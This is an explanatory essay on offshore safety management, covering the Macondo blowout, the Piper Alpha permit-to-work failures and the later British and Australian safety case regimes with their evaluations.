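BP assessed the risks of the Macondo well with a tool from 2001 called Beyond the Best, designed to make drilling more efficient. The tool defined risks as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". In January 2010 a draft BP plan warned that registers made with this tool often left out major hazards. BP finished the Macondo register later that month without correcting the problem. The register put the cost of losing control of the well at $1 million to $3 million, a medium impact. This was apparently the cost of losing the hole, for instance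 to stuck drillpipe, rather than the cost of a blowout. For medium risks BP required further precautions only "where cost beneficial", so the team proposed none.

BP knew that ordinary risk assessment handles rare disasters badly, and had designed a separate Major Accident Risk process for them. Staff estimated how likely each major accident was and how bad it would be, then examined the barriers against it. The process covered hired rigs as well as BP's own. In January 2010 BP named blowouts as one of the two highest major-accident risks for its Gulf drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But according to the Chemical Safety Board, BP did not apply the process to the Deepwater Horizon or any other hired rig. The resulting action plans covered only drilling rigs that BP owned. It owned just one in the Gulf, so most of its blowout risk there lay with hired rigs that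 the plans left out.

A May 2008 presentation to BP's Gulf drilling managers proposed that BP and its contractors go through the bowtie diagrams together, with a chart showing which company looked after each barrier. Investigators found little evidence that BP pursued the proposal.

BP and Transocean had a five-page bridging document, meant to settle which company's rules applied where their safety management systems met. Its main table covered fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. Only incident reporting had much to do with blowouts. The document also provided for a joint steering team that would meet every quarter, but set no date for forming one. In February 2010 a BP team reviewed the bridging documents for its hired rigs and found most of them outdated or poorly understood. In 2012 and 2013 regulators who audited eleven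 North Sea rigs also found unclear roles in bridging documents.

### The negative test

The misread test of 20 April shows how these gaps affected a crew. In a negative test, the crew deliberately makes the fluid in the well too light by replacing some of the mud with seawater. It closes the blowout preventer to stop the heavy fluid above from pressing down on the well, then releases the trapped pressure and watches. If the cement at the bottom is sound, nothing flows and the pressure does not come back.

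BP normally put its well plans through five stages of review by specialists. For an exploratory well, it sensibly left the abandonment plan until later, because it did not yet know what the well would contain. But BP did not normally put the finished abandonment plan through the same review. At Macondo, its engineers worked out the plan in the final week.

| April 2010 | From and to | What they sent |
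|---|---|---|
| 14 | BP engineer to a BP well site leader | Email with first ideas for the plan |
| 15 | BP engineer to BP staff and the mud contractor | 21-page programme for the last part of the well |
| 16 | BP to the federal regulator | Permit application with a one-page plan in eight steps |
| 16 | BP well site leader to Transocean's crew | One-page summary that omitted the negative test |
| 18 | BP engineer and BP team leader | Emails changing the test to suit an unusually deep cement plug |
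| 20, about 07:30 | BP to the mud contractor's fluids specialist | Telephone calls about the plan |
| 20, about 10:00 | BP engineer to BP staff | Short "Ops Note" modifying the plan |
| 20, about 15:00 | Fluids specialist to the crew | Procedure for replacing the mud |

BP had no formal process for approving Ops Notes, and it did not include Transocean in the discussions. Onshore, the two companies had manuals, engineering standards and a list of 106 operations that needed written procedures, but the crew had a one-page summary and a sheet from the mud contractor, M-I SWACO. The sheet covered the types and volumes of fluid, and the specialist who wrote it had only a general knowledge of negative tests. The instruction for the test itself was "Close annular and conduct negative test". The annular is a rubber seal in the blowout preventer.

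The sheet lacked a number the crew needed. Before the test, they pumped a spacer, a thick fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart, down the well. They then pumped seawater to push the spacer up past the blowout preventer. The specialist assumed the pumps were about 96 per cent efficient, but their actual efficiency was only about 90 per cent, so the crew pumped too little seawater and some of the spacer stayed in and below the blowout preventer.

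The pressure gauge could have revealed that the fluids were out of place. Had they been in the right place, the mud and spacer outside the drillpipe would have pressed down with 2,766 and 1,044 pounds per square inch (psi), and the seawater inside would have pushed back with 2,223 psi, so the gauge would have shown about 1,600 psi. It showed 2,300 psi. Nobody had told the crew what reading to expect, so they had no particular reason to find this one strange.

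Over the next three hours, pressure in the drillpipe kept returning after the crew released it. They then switched to the kill line, a narrow pipe between the blowout preventer and the rig, because the permit specified it. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, probably because the misplaced spacer had plugged it. The drillpipe was still under pressure, which a respected Transocean supervisor reportedly attributed to heavy mud pressing on the rubber seal from above. Later analysis did not support this explanation. Witnesses dispute whether everyone accepted it, but the crew went on to remove the mud.

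Transocean's policy required a procedure written for this test on this well. The Chemical Safety Board could find only a generic one for the rig, which did not mention spacer or call for the drillpipe's depth. Another generic procedure covered the next job, replacing the mud in the riser, the pipe between seabed and rig. It listed hazards such as slipping on spilled mud, but not a blowout. Transocean also required written daily instructions to the driller, and it had issued an advisory only days earlier on using them to highlight moments when a single barrier holds back the well. There is no evidence that the crew used them as Transocean intended.

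After the accident, BP called its instructions "broad, operational guidelines" and said it had expected the crew to follow its regular practice. An expert hired by BP argued that a trained crew does not need to be told how to run a negative test. This is partly right, since the crew was experienced and no document could have covered everything. But the crew had used at least six different negative test procedures since August 2007, so it had no single regular practice to follow. Transocean said that writing the procedure was BP's job. With a proper procedure, the crew would at least have known that the number they got was wrong, though they might still have explained it away, as they did the returning pressure, and lost the well.

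### Changes that nobody assessed

Some of the conditions that made the test hard to interpret came from late substitutions. The spacer was leftover material for plugging leaks in the rock, and nobody had tested it as a spacer. The contractor foamed the cement at the bottom of the well, mixing in gas to make it lighter, but the cement was left over from another well and contained an additive that suppresses foam. The companies treated the substitutes as equivalent to what they replaced, so nobody checked whether they would perform as expected.

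Senior BP managers approved one change assessment that week, for the steel pipe lining the well. It mentioned the cement job and the danger of fracturing the rock, but not the difficulties of foamed cement or the crew's need to watch for a failure. BP's cementing guidance warned that foamed cement could differ greatly from its design and that poor cement could lead to loss of well control. The BP team leader responsible for starting an assessment of the changes to the test did not start one, later explaining that the changes had not seemed significant and that the team was experienced. Transocean wrote no change assessments at Macondo, though it later criticised BP for the same omission.

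### Faults inside the blowout preventer

With the mud gone, the crew depended on the blowout preventer. If an explosion cut the preventer off from the rig, an emergency system called the deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram, which cuts the drillpipe and seals the well. Either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow, could trigger the deadman.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, faulty wiring had drained a 27-volt battery, which disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, somebody had wired a valve's two magnetic coils to oppose each other, so the valve would have stayed shut if both had power. But a 9-volt battery in that pod had run down and disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve. The deadman therefore probably worked on 20 April only because one fault cancelled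 out another. The ram still did not seal the well, because pressure had bent the drillpipe out of position.

The faults in the blowout preventer's control pods existed before Transocean lowered it to the Macondo well. The weekly tests could not find them because they covered only the parts that crews use in daily drilling, and neither US rules nor industry guidance called for testing the deadman system. In that condition, the pods would have failed the manufacturer's factory test. The industry has since introduced deadman tests, but the Chemical Safety Board warns that these could still miss such faults, because the ram can close even if only one of the two pods works.

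Transocean's policy required an assessment of any change to safety systems or critical equipment, and the company kept change records for this blowout preventer. The Chemical Safety Board recommends studying such records over several years for signs that the management system is weakening. But people fill in a change form only when they mean to alter something, not when they cross a wire by mistake, so only a test of the wiring would have found these faults.

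The ram had another weakness, which could have been found without a test. According to the manufacturer's published figures, it could not reliably cut the drillpipe the crew used before switching to a different pipe for the final job. For long periods, the last physical barrier on the bowtie might therefore have failed in an emergency even if it had been wired perfectly.

### What the companies counted and rewarded

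Both companies measured personal safety and rewarded staff for it, and both had low injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found no process safety measures in the BP staff's individual performance plans that it examined. Transocean had recognised that it needed such measures, but its bonuses still gave too little weight to preventing major accidents.

Transocean did measure process safety. Its annual well control report recorded 121 events in 2009 on wells belonging to 32 operators. The company also tracked how much oil, gas or water entered the well during each influx, or kick, before the crew noticed. In 84 per cent of kicks the volume was under 20 barrels, and Transocean considered anything larger "less than ideal". In the report, Transocean named gas and mud bursting out of the riser as its biggest concern, and advised crews to treat every sign of a kick as a real one. These were good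 indicators, but they seem to have had little influence on pay or on the work at Macondo.

The crew had a clear warning on 8 March 2010, when the Macondo well flowed for about 30 minutes before anyone noticed and 35 barrels entered it. BP's drilling rules required a report in its electronic incident system, followed by a search for causes in the management system and corrective actions with deadlines. BP filed no report and opened no formal investigation. One of its well site leaders later said that he had not known of the rule and that people working in the deepwater Gulf did not normally report such events. Six weeks later, the crew failed to notice another flow for almost an hour. BP's failure to follow its rules in March is better evidence of a paper system than the missing test procedure is, because managers knew about the kick and the lapse was normal practice.

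### The North Sea near miss

Transocean had an even closer warning from the North Sea. On 23 December 2009, its rig Sedco 711 was working on a well for Shell. After a barrier in the well passed a test much like the one at Macondo, the crew began replacing the heavy fluid above it with lighter fluid. The barrier then failed. The crew had sent the returning fluid to reserve tanks, where they could not easily measure it, and they attributed the signs they did see to other causes. Gas and mud burst onto the rig, but nothing ignited and the blowout preventer sealed the well.

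Shell's investigators wrote that faith in the test had "led to a blinkered approach". They called for better written procedures, clearer instructions to drillers and a review of the bridging document. Transocean's own review found weak risk assessment and no clear procedures for an underweight well. The company had seen similar problems in February 2009, after a kick on another of its rigs, off West Africa.

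At the end of March 2010, Transocean's well operations manager in the Gulf was still "on the fence" about issuing an advisory. North Sea colleagues replied that Shell expected one. The Gulf version, dated 5 April, called the accident a "well control event" and proposed new wording for the manual, including "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested". The North Sea version, issued nine days later, also described the misplaced faith in the test, the eleven days of lost work and the cost of about €5.2 million.

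The Deepwater Horizon's crew received neither version of the advisory. The manager who should have forwarded the Gulf version was on holiday when it arrived, and the stand-in did not send it on. Transocean also posted it in an electronic library that alerted only subscribers. The Chemical Safety Board points out that nobody had the job of checking that the advisory reached the rigs.

The email might not have prevented the disaster. It described almost exactly the mistake the crew was about to make, but it mostly told people to stay alert, and the crew may well have believed they already were. It did not explain why a capable crew had trusted a test over its instruments, or give the next crew a figure to compare with the gauge. The near miss also weakens Transocean's explanation that US rules had allowed it to use lesser tools, because a Transocean crew had just made much the same mistake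 in Britain, which required safety cases.

### How other investigators judged the companies

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) similarly criticizes the companies, concluding that their "actions, policies, and procedures" did not provide an approach to safety that matched the risks of the well. It faults the policies themselves, whereas the Chemical Safety Board mostly finds good policies that nobody applied. The evidence partly supports both views. Transocean's scale for rating blowouts would have misled even a diligent user, but BP's Major Accident Risk process was a serious method that its staff never used on this rig.

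The Coast Guard's report was one volume of a joint federal investigation, and the offshore regulator wrote the other. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council cite the regulator's volume as finding that none of the critical operational decisions at Macondo went through a formal risk assessment. The change assessment for the well's steel lining was a partial exception, but it did not help.

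The two inquiries differ more over blame. The Coast Guard's volume judged whether Transocean, the Marshall Islands and the certifiers had followed the rules. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council declined to assign responsibility to particular companies or to judge systematically whether they had complied. They were also more cautious about cost-cutting. They reported that earlier inquiries, including the joint investigation, had found that managers did not ensure that saving time and money left the overall risk unaffected. They added that no available evidence showed anyone explicitly deciding to accept more risk to save money. Both findings can be true, since a team that has not assessed a risk is unlikely to record a decision to accept it.

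The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommend that the operator have ultimate responsibility for the well, because only the operator can see all of it. BP had that view at Macondo but still left the details of the negative test to the crew.

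## Piper Alpha's permit-to-work system and the origin of the safety case

Britain's safety cases, which Transocean needed for its North Sea rigs but not for its Gulf rigs, originated in an earlier disaster. On 6 July 1988 Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Its operator, Occidental, had a written permit-to-work system to stop anyone from starting a machine that someone else had taken apart. The crew routinely failed to follow it, while senior managers assumed that it worked. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, proposed the safety case so that operators would have to show that such systems worked in practice.

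### What a permit is for

Platform crews work in shifts around the clock, and a repair often outlasts the shift that began it. The workers going off duty have to tell their replacements what they have left dismantled, and they do this with a form called a permit to work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the principles in *Why are permit to work systems important?*. A responsible person writes down the job, its timing and which parts of the plant are safe. The workers sign to show that they understand the risks, and when they finish they hand the plant back to the operators.

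If a job runs over, workers should leave it in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. Staff should link related permits and display them in an orderly way so anyone can check which machines are out of service. HSE also points out that issuing a permit does not make a job safe. The permit helps only if the person about to start the machine knows what is written on the form.

### The night of 6 July

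Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen and had produced oil since December 1976. Its wells also produced gas, and equipment on the platform separated a liquid called condensate, mostly propane, from the gas. Two pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the oil pipeline, with one running and the other on standby. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) reconstructs the day of the disaster from evidence given to the inquiry.

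That morning, workers took out a permit for maintenance on pump A. The pump's pressure relief valve was the last on the platform that needed recertifying. With the pump out of service, they removed the valve in the early afternoon under a separate permit. They almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate, called a blind flange, but nobody tested the plate for leaks. They recertified the valve but ran out of time to refit it. At about the evening shift change, someone returned the valve permit to the control room and suspended the job until the next day.

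The night shift knew that pump A was out of service. But *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, reports that nobody mentioned the valve at the handover. Neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded that the valve had been removed.

The permit was little help because the crew kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room, and filed them by trade instead of by location (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). The valve was also one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so someone at the pump might not have noticed that it was missing.

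At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. As far as they knew, maintenance on pump A had not yet begun, so it was reasonable to consider using it. A production supervisor collected the permit for pump A and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it too, but nothing directed them to the separate permit for the pump's valve. Nobody had locked pump A's isolation valves shut either, so the operators only had to restore the electricity and reconnect the air supply that opened those valves.

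The inquiry concluded that condensate then escaped around the plate, and that as little as 30 kg could have caused the first explosion, at about 22:00. The walls between the modules could withstand fire but not a blast. The explosion wrecked the control room and broke a pipe in the next module, starting a large oil fire. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew usually left them on manual to avoid sucking divers into the water intakes, and smoke stopped the men who tried to reach the pumps and start them by hand.

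Three gas pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The first ruptured 20 minutes after the explosion, initially releasing about three tonnes of gas a second, and the other two followed within the next hour. Many of the men had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, but smoke had covered the landing deck within about a minute of the explosion. Nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. At least 81 men were inside the main block when it slid into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. The disaster killed 167 people, including two crew members of a rescue boat, and 109 of the deaths were from smoke.

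Some of this account is inferred, because most of the equipment stayed on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry also heard a rival theory, that ice-like deposits had blocked pipework at pump B and caused a leak there. Lawyers for the Crown thought this was technically feasible but that the survivors' evidence pointed against it. The criticism of the permit system does not depend on where the leak was, because witnesses also described how the crew used permits on ordinary days. Macleod and Richardson suggest that the uncertainty was useful, since companies with excellent permit systems might otherwise have thought they had nothing to learn from the report.

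### How the crew used permits

Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the work site and sign off each permit together. At the end of a shift, however, operators were busy with their own handover, and maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. The lead production operators did not go through the suspended permits at the shift change. CCPS adds that permits often lacked signatures and gas test results, and that some workers knew about continuing problems with handovers and logs.

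According to Macleod and Richardson, the inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, people did not comply with it, they had not been trained enough and nobody monitored it. Piper Alpha is therefore not simply a case of people ignoring a good system. If the crew had followed the procedure that evening, an operator would have inspected the site and probably seen that the valve was gone. But the operator would still have had to tell the night shift, and Occidental had no written procedure for handovers.

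Cullen criticised both the permit system and how people used it. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* quotes him telling a 2013 conference that the system was inadequate and that people still "habitually and frequently departed from" it. In a 2018 speech, he repeated his report's description of a system "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

### The warnings Occidental had

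On 7 September 1987, ten months before the explosion, a rigger died in an accident on Piper Alpha. The night shift had improvised during a lifting job without taking out the additional permit this required, and the day shift had not passed on enough information. According to Cullen, the board of inquiry into the accident did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance supervisors. Occidental took some action, but it had no lasting effect on what crews did. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, had also investigated, and that Occidental had been prosecuted and fined (Hansard, 1990).

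The best evidence that the permit system existed mainly on paper is that the same two weaknesses had already caused a death, managers and the regulator both knew of it, and crews still went on working in much the same way. A single forgotten valve would be weaker evidence, because workers on a well-run platform could also forget one.

Occidental had also received warnings about the gas pipelines. In 1986 consultants advised that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and that the pipelines would take hours to depressurise. In 1987 a member of the company's loss prevention department described an even greater danger to the people on board. Early in 1988 the facilities engineering manager reported that a fire fed by a large stock of oil or gas could threaten the structure within 10 to 15 minutes.

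Managers did not accept that this would happen. They rejected fireproofing for the structure and shut-off valves on the seabed as impractical, and relied on emergency valves and a water system that the first explosion put out of action. They may have been partly right about the seabed valves, since Cullen did not recommend making them compulsory at once and asked for research to make them cheaper and more reliable. But he criticized Occidental's "dangerously superficial approach" of rejecting the warnings on "merely a qualitative opinion", without systematically assessing the hazard.

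### Why monitoring and inspection missed it

Vielvoye (1990), who summarised the inquiry's report for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, writes that managers concluded the permit system was working because they heard of no problems. But managers will also hear of no problems if nobody is checking for them, and Cullen found little if any monitoring of handovers.

Audits have the same weakness if the auditor only reads the procedure and asks people whether they follow it. Cullen's inquiry concluded that auditors must check what people actually do, as well as what they should do or say they do. For the permit system, that meant watching a shift change. Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers ask themselves when they last audited a critical procedure on the night shift.

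Department of Energy inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before it exploded. They checked a sample of the platform's equipment and arrangements to judge its safety as a whole. Cullen found their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed clear deficiencies they could easily have found.

The inspectorate was short of people. Frank Dobson, who spoke for the opposition when the report came out, said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. He also told MPs that Cullen "did not question the effectiveness of the inspection system in its own terms", which is hard to reconcile with the words Vielvoye quotes from the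 report. But Cullen also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever show how well an operator managed safety, so hiring more inspectors would not have been enough.

### What Cullen proposed

The government published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990 and accepted all 106 recommendations the same day. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation. Each safety case had to show that the company's safety management system was adequate, major hazards were under control, and people would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape.

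The safety case was meant from the start to remedy management systems that existed only on paper. Occidental could probably have written a respectable description of its permit system in 1988, so requiring it to describe the system would not have changed much. Cullen therefore wanted operators to set performance standards, explain how they would monitor them, and audit whether people followed the system. The regulator would review a selection of those audits, carry out its own where necessary, and inspect the results on the platforms. Wakeham told Parliament that there had to be reliable assurance that safety measures were "not only adopted, but consistently put into practice".

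In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), Barrell, the first head of the new offshore regulator, explained how this would work and called the safety management system the heart of the safety case. Operators would have to keep revising the case so that its procedures matched "operational reality". Their auditors would have to be independent of the managers who ran the work, and would have to check both whether people met the company's standards and whether those standards were good enough. Barrell also defended the requirement that the regulator formally accept each case. Operators of hazardous sites on land only had to give the authorities certain information, but offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and he argued that it made little sense to demand a demonstration without judging it.

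Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy to a new division of HSE. The department also issued exploration licences, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. Wakeham, however, said Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production first. The new division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, with a target of about 400 by 1994. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

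### Goals instead of detailed rules

*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) recounts how Britain had tried detailed rules. At first, the law only required companies to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to use the industry's own code. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 people died. Parliament passed an Act in 1971 that allowed ministers to make detailed regulations, but officials did not finish them until 1980. The rules on well control came last, more than three years after Piper Alpha began producing oil.

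Slowness was only part of the problem. In 1972 a government committee on workplace safety under Lord Robens warned that detailed rules led people to think safety was the government's job. Cullen similarly objected that many offshore regulations dictated a solution instead of an objective, and that some had fallen behind the technology. Operators might concentrate on complying with them at the expense of wider safety, and might avoid a better method because the rules did not mention it. When a regulation sets a goal instead, such as controlling the risk of a gas fire, the operator has to work out what its own platform needs and defend its answer.

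Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules, and the permit system shows why. He recommended that every permit system include a procedure for locking and tagging isolation valves. A lock on pump A would have made the night shift stop and find out who had fitted it, even if nobody had mentioned the valve at the handover.

### The doubts of unions, workers and researchers

The new arrangements depended on workers reporting when practice departed from the safety case, and many people doubted that they would dare to do so. Tombs (1990), a researcher on industrial accidents, argued that companies treated workers and their unions as outsiders with no legitimate voice on safety. In a March 1991 parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1991), the Labour MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers who asked questions, even about safety, risked having "not required back" put on their files. Wakeham asked for evidence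 and said the government would not tolerate victimisation. A year later, Parliament gave offshore safety representatives legal protection against dismissal for doing their job.

The unions wanted to appoint safety representatives themselves, as they could on land. The whole offshore workforce elected them instead, under regulations from 1989. Cullen accepted that union backing could give representatives credibility and help them resist pressure, but he did not recommend replacing elections. Relatively few offshore workers belonged to a union, so union appointments would have left much of the workforce without a representative.

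For *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, Whyte, Tombs and Smith asked offshore workers in the mid-1990s how the new system was working. They interviewed a small group for a pilot study and did not claim it was representative. The industry was then trying to cut the capital cost of new developments by at least 30 per cent, and its leaders maintained that this would not harm safety. Whyte and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to assume that cutting costs and protecting safety would always be compatible.

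Most of the workers considered the safety committees an improvement on the earlier informal arrangements, though one put the improvement at 1 per cent. Another thought the system of representatives had made things worse, because it looked good on paper and let the operator become complacent. All of them agreed that fear of reprisal kept representatives from raising certain issues, usually the larger ones that might affect production. A former representative said that if a welder's equipment was not earthed, the company would fix it quickly and use the repair to look good. But if a representative demanded that the company apply the rules on hazardous substances to a major job, the company would refuse and the representative would not be back.

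## Offshore safety cases in Britain and Australia: how they work and when they fail

The workers whom Whyte and colleagues interviewed described the safety case system in its first years. Britain still uses that system. The 1992 law had 17 regulations and 8 schedules. The current one, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), has 41 regulations and 14 schedules, partly because it implements a European Union directive enacted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Australia also decided to require safety cases offshore after studying Cullen's report.

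Serious problems have continued under both regimes. Between 2004 and 2007, British inspectors found more than half of the installations they visited in poor condition, although the law required each one to have an accepted safety case. In 2009, a well off Australia blew out and leaked for ten weeks. Many specialists still think safety cases work better than the alternatives, and they may be right, but nobody has shown it with accident figures.

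### What British law requires

The operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig must prepare the safety case. The case must show that the company has an adequate management system and controls its hazards, as Cullen wanted, and also that it manages its contractors satisfactorily and has arrangements for audit. A platform operator sends the case to the regulator at least six months before starting work, and a rig owner at least three months before moving the rig into place. Neither may operate until the regulator accepts the case. The regulator is now the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), a partnership between HSE and an environmental agency.

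Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the company's own description of its work becomes legally binding. If the case describes a permit system, for example, the company commits an offence by not following it, unless following it would have been unsafe and there was no time to revise the case. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, calls this a kind of prescription in which the company writes the detailed rules and the government enforces them. Wilkinson regulated safety cases in Britain before becoming an offshore safety official in Australia.

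The company's list of safety-critical elements has to cover software as well as equipment. An independent verifier tests the items on the list and looks at work in progress, and the company must act on the verifier's reports. If a verifier thinks the list leaves something out, the company has to record the objection. Verifiers may not check anything they have been responsible for, but the company still chooses them. On the Deepwater Horizon, testing the blowout preventer's two control pods separately would probably have revealed the crossed wires, but a verifier would have had to think of asking for that test.

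Wells are regulated differently from platforms. The firm in charge of a well must have an independent examiner review the well's design and construction, and must notify the regulator, usually at least 21 days before work begins. The firm may then start unless the regulator objects. By law, no well operation counts as a material change to an installation's safety case, so the regulator never has to accept a well the way it accepts a platform.

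The company must review the whole case at least once every five years. According to *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), from the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), reviewers should re-examine the basic assumptions, take account of ageing equipment and newer standards, and consult the workforce. OMAR acknowledges a summary of the review and may decide to inspect, but it does not assess or accept the review itself. Australian law is stricter on this point, because operators must submit a revised safety case every five years for the regulator to accept or reject.

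After British regulators accept a safety case, the 2015 regulations allow them to order a review or a revision, and if the revision is not good enough, they can suspend the case and shut the installation. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), by two consultants at ERM in Aberdeen, understates these powers when it says that regulators can comment only on material changes to an accepted case and breaches of it.

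Inspectors also visit installations to compare them with their safety cases. Wilkinson reports that differences were not unusual. Some well-managed installations had submitted poor documents, and some poor installations had submitted documents that made conditions look better than they were.

### What the regime needs in order to work

Hopkins argues that a safety case regime has five parts and works only if all five are present. Companies must have a systematic method for managing hazards, and workers must take part in it. Each company must argue its case to a regulator, and that regulator must be competent, independent and well funded. The law must also impose a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

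The general duty matters most when a company argues that a particular rule does not apply. In 2009 US officials proposed to fine BP a further $87 million over its Texas City refinery. They wanted the refinery's existing relief valves to meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that it could not count as generally accepted good practice because most US refineries had older valves that did not meet it. Hopkins argues that under a general duty, a court would ask whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and BP's technical argument would not help it.

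Hopkins thinks many countries have passed safety case legislation and then neglected the regulator. The people who assess a safety case have to understand how major accidents happen and be able to argue with a company's risk managers as equals, so governments must pay them much more than inspectors usually earn. Without that expertise, regulators end up accepting safety cases they can't properly assess.

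A parliament can create the general duty and the obligation to submit a safety case in a single Act, but recruiting skilled inspectors takes money and years. Interviews by Whyte and colleagues suggest that workers' participation is even harder to secure.

### The 1995 evaluation

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) is the most detailed early attempt to find out whether the new law was working. HSE carried out two of the five studies itself and paid Aberdeen University researchers to do the other three, partly so that people in the industry would answer frankly.

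| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Interviews at 21 companies: 16 operators and 5 rig owners | 9 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems |
| Workers | 1,102 questionnaires, mostly from passengers at heliports | 72% felt more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks; 8 people felt less confident |
| Costs | Figures from most of the same companies | £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion across the industry by the end of 1995 |
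| HSE's assessments | Records up to March 1995 | 588 written objections serious enough to prevent acceptance, or possibly prevent it |
| Estimated risk | Safety cases for 13 installations | Expected deaths fall from 4.0 to 1.19 a year |

The last result, a reduction of about 70 per cent, is the most striking, but it was estimated rather than observed. HSE took both figures from the companies' own safety cases, and the lower one assumes that the companies would finish all their planned work. Three old platforms account for 82 per cent of the reduction, or about 2.3 of the 2.8 deaths a year, and the other ten installations together account for the rest. HSE did not credit the regulations alone, because companies had also made changes on their own initiative after Piper Alpha.

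The questionnaires measured confidence, but some of the confident respondents misunderstood what a safety case was. Nearly a quarter of the workers thought it was a set of instructions from HSE to the company. Among safety representatives, 19 per cent did not seem to know that managers had a legal duty to consult them about the safety case.

Physical changes to the platforms are better evidence, because companies do not usually spend a lot of money for the sake of paperwork. While one operator was preparing a safety case, its staff realised that long stretches of pipework on a 1970s platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and the company spent about £6 million on modifications. Another operator built separate accommodation for its crew and linked it to the platform by a 70-metre bridge, a distance it calculated from the likely effects of a pipeline failure. Wilkinson, who gives both examples,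 thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, before any official reads it. Objections from HSE's assessors also led to new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

In a limited sample of the assessors' objections, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent risk analysis, and only 15 per cent management systems, which Barrell had called the heart of the safety case. One likely reason for the small share on management is that a specialist can judge a fire wall from drawings but cannot tell from a document whether the night shift reads its permits.

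Drilling company managers told the Aberdeen researchers that the law was a response to a fire on a production platform, and doubted that it was relevant to drilling.

### Key Programme 3

In the 1990s, low oil prices led companies to cut their offshore workforce and maintenance, according to Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Many platforms were also reaching the end of their design life.

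Signs of trouble appeared early. In a 1990s article, Woolfson, a Glasgow researcher who had co-written a critical study of the industry, described a government inspection of Piper Bravo, Piper Alpha's replacement. Some sources told him that 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly during a shutdown. The inspectors listed omissions going back nearly a year, then asked the owners to reply in writing within 28 days. Woolfson blamed the government's wish to deregulate, and claimed that companies had helped choose which rules it would remove.

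In 2002 two workers died because equipment had deteriorated. HSE responded with Key Programme 3, a set of inspections between 2004 and 2007 that examined how companies maintained their safety-critical elements. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, three inspectors, two of them technical specialists, questioned the company onshore and offshore from standard templates. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance.

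The teams visited nearly 100 installations, about 40 per cent of those in British waters. Nearly 60 per cent did not meet the desired standard for the physical state of the plant, Offshore Technology reported. HSE's Steve Walker told the magazine that some installations were good, but inspectors were worried by how much conditions varied within a single company. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. A backlog that size would take one person about twelve and a half years at forty hours a week. It is seven times the overdue work that BP's auditors counted on the Deepwater Horizon, though the two figures cover different kinds of work. Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) reported that many senior managers were not making adequate use of the data they had on the condition of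 their equipment.

HSE chose which installations to inspect, so the other 60 per cent may have been in better or worse condition. Corroded plant also does not always mean a failed barrier. But a company's platforms normally share its policies, so the variation between them is hard to explain if its management system governed maintenance. The findings about managers suggest that people who could have acted on the information received it but did not act.

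The inspections also count in the regime's favour. Because the law made companies identify their safety-critical elements, HSE knew what to examine, and it uncovered an industry-wide problem without waiting for a disaster. SHP reported in 2009 that the industry had made good progress by the time HSE checked again.

The improvement did not last. According to HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*, HSE concluded after a later programme that companies had become willing to accept more deterioration in their barriers against major accidents. Astutis, a training company, says HSE's offshore figures for 2024 were good on injuries but poor on compliance. Inspectors raised 616 issues that year, most often about maintenance and the control of work, which includes permits.

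### Why safety cases grow and crews stop reading them

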